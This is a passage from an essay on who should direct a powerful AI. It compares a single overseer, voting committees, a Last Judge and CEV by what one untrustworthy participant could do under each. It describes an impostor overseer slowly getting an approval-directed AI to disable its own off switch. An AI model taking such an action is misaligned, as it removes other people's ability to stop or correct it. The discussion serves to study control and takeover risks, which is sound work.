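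But five years with a very powerful AI may be enough for an impostor to make his removal impossible. A patient one would approve only reasonable actions at first, and later approve one that disabled the off switch. Formal power to remove him may not be enough either, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman. An approval-directed AI therefore needs limits that Hugh's approval cannot override, and someone else has to control those limits.

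### Does every arrangement trust someone?

A defender of the one-person design can reply that all these alternatives also require trusting people. A veto relies on the judge, a group relies on whoever wrote its voting rule, and CEV relies on the programmers who decide how to extrapolate everyone's volition. If trust is unavoidable, the defender might say, it is better to place it in one person whom the selectors have examined closely.

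Every arrangement requires trusting someone, but arrangements differ in how much power they give each person. We can compare them by supposing that exactly one participant is untrustworthy and everyone else is honest and competent.

| Arrangement | What the untrustworthy participant could do |
|---|---|
| One person, fixed definition | Decide the whole future, permanently |
| One person who may hand over | The same, by not handing over |
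| Majority of three | Nothing alone, but sell the deciding vote if the others disagree |
| Three who must all agree | Block everything, or demand a price for agreeing |
| Last Judge | Reject a good plan, or approve a bad one that somebody else made by mistake |
| Approval-directed AI that others can stop | Whatever they can do before the others act, including lasting damage |
| CEV, as one member of the public | Almost nothing, unless the bargaining rule rewards threats |

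A dishonest programmer could do far more under CEV than the last row suggests, by quietly changing whose wishes counted. Under the one-person design, the programmer could substitute their own data for the chosen person's. That design therefore relies on the programmers as much as CEV does, and on the chosen person as well.

The defender's better argument is that CEV could fail without any single villain. If most people would still be selfish after idealization, as Yudkowsky feared, a well-chosen person might do better than humanity as a whole. If CEV had a 60% chance of going well, the chosen person had a 90% chance, and the failures were equally bad, selectors should prefer the person. But they would need tests good enough to justify the 90%, and no known test of altruism comes close. They would also have to consider how bad each failure would be, since a cruel individual need not protect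 anyone, while a selfish majority might still protect the interests of most living people.

Selectors who preferred a small number of people could combine the checks. If three people reached conclusions by majority and a separate judge reviewed them, the chance of an unsuitable majority getting its way would be 0.028 × 0.37, or about 1%, using the earlier figures. This estimate again assumes that the failures are independent, so the same committee should not appoint both the three and the judge. A corrupt committee that filled all four seats could decide the whole future, just as a single impostor could.
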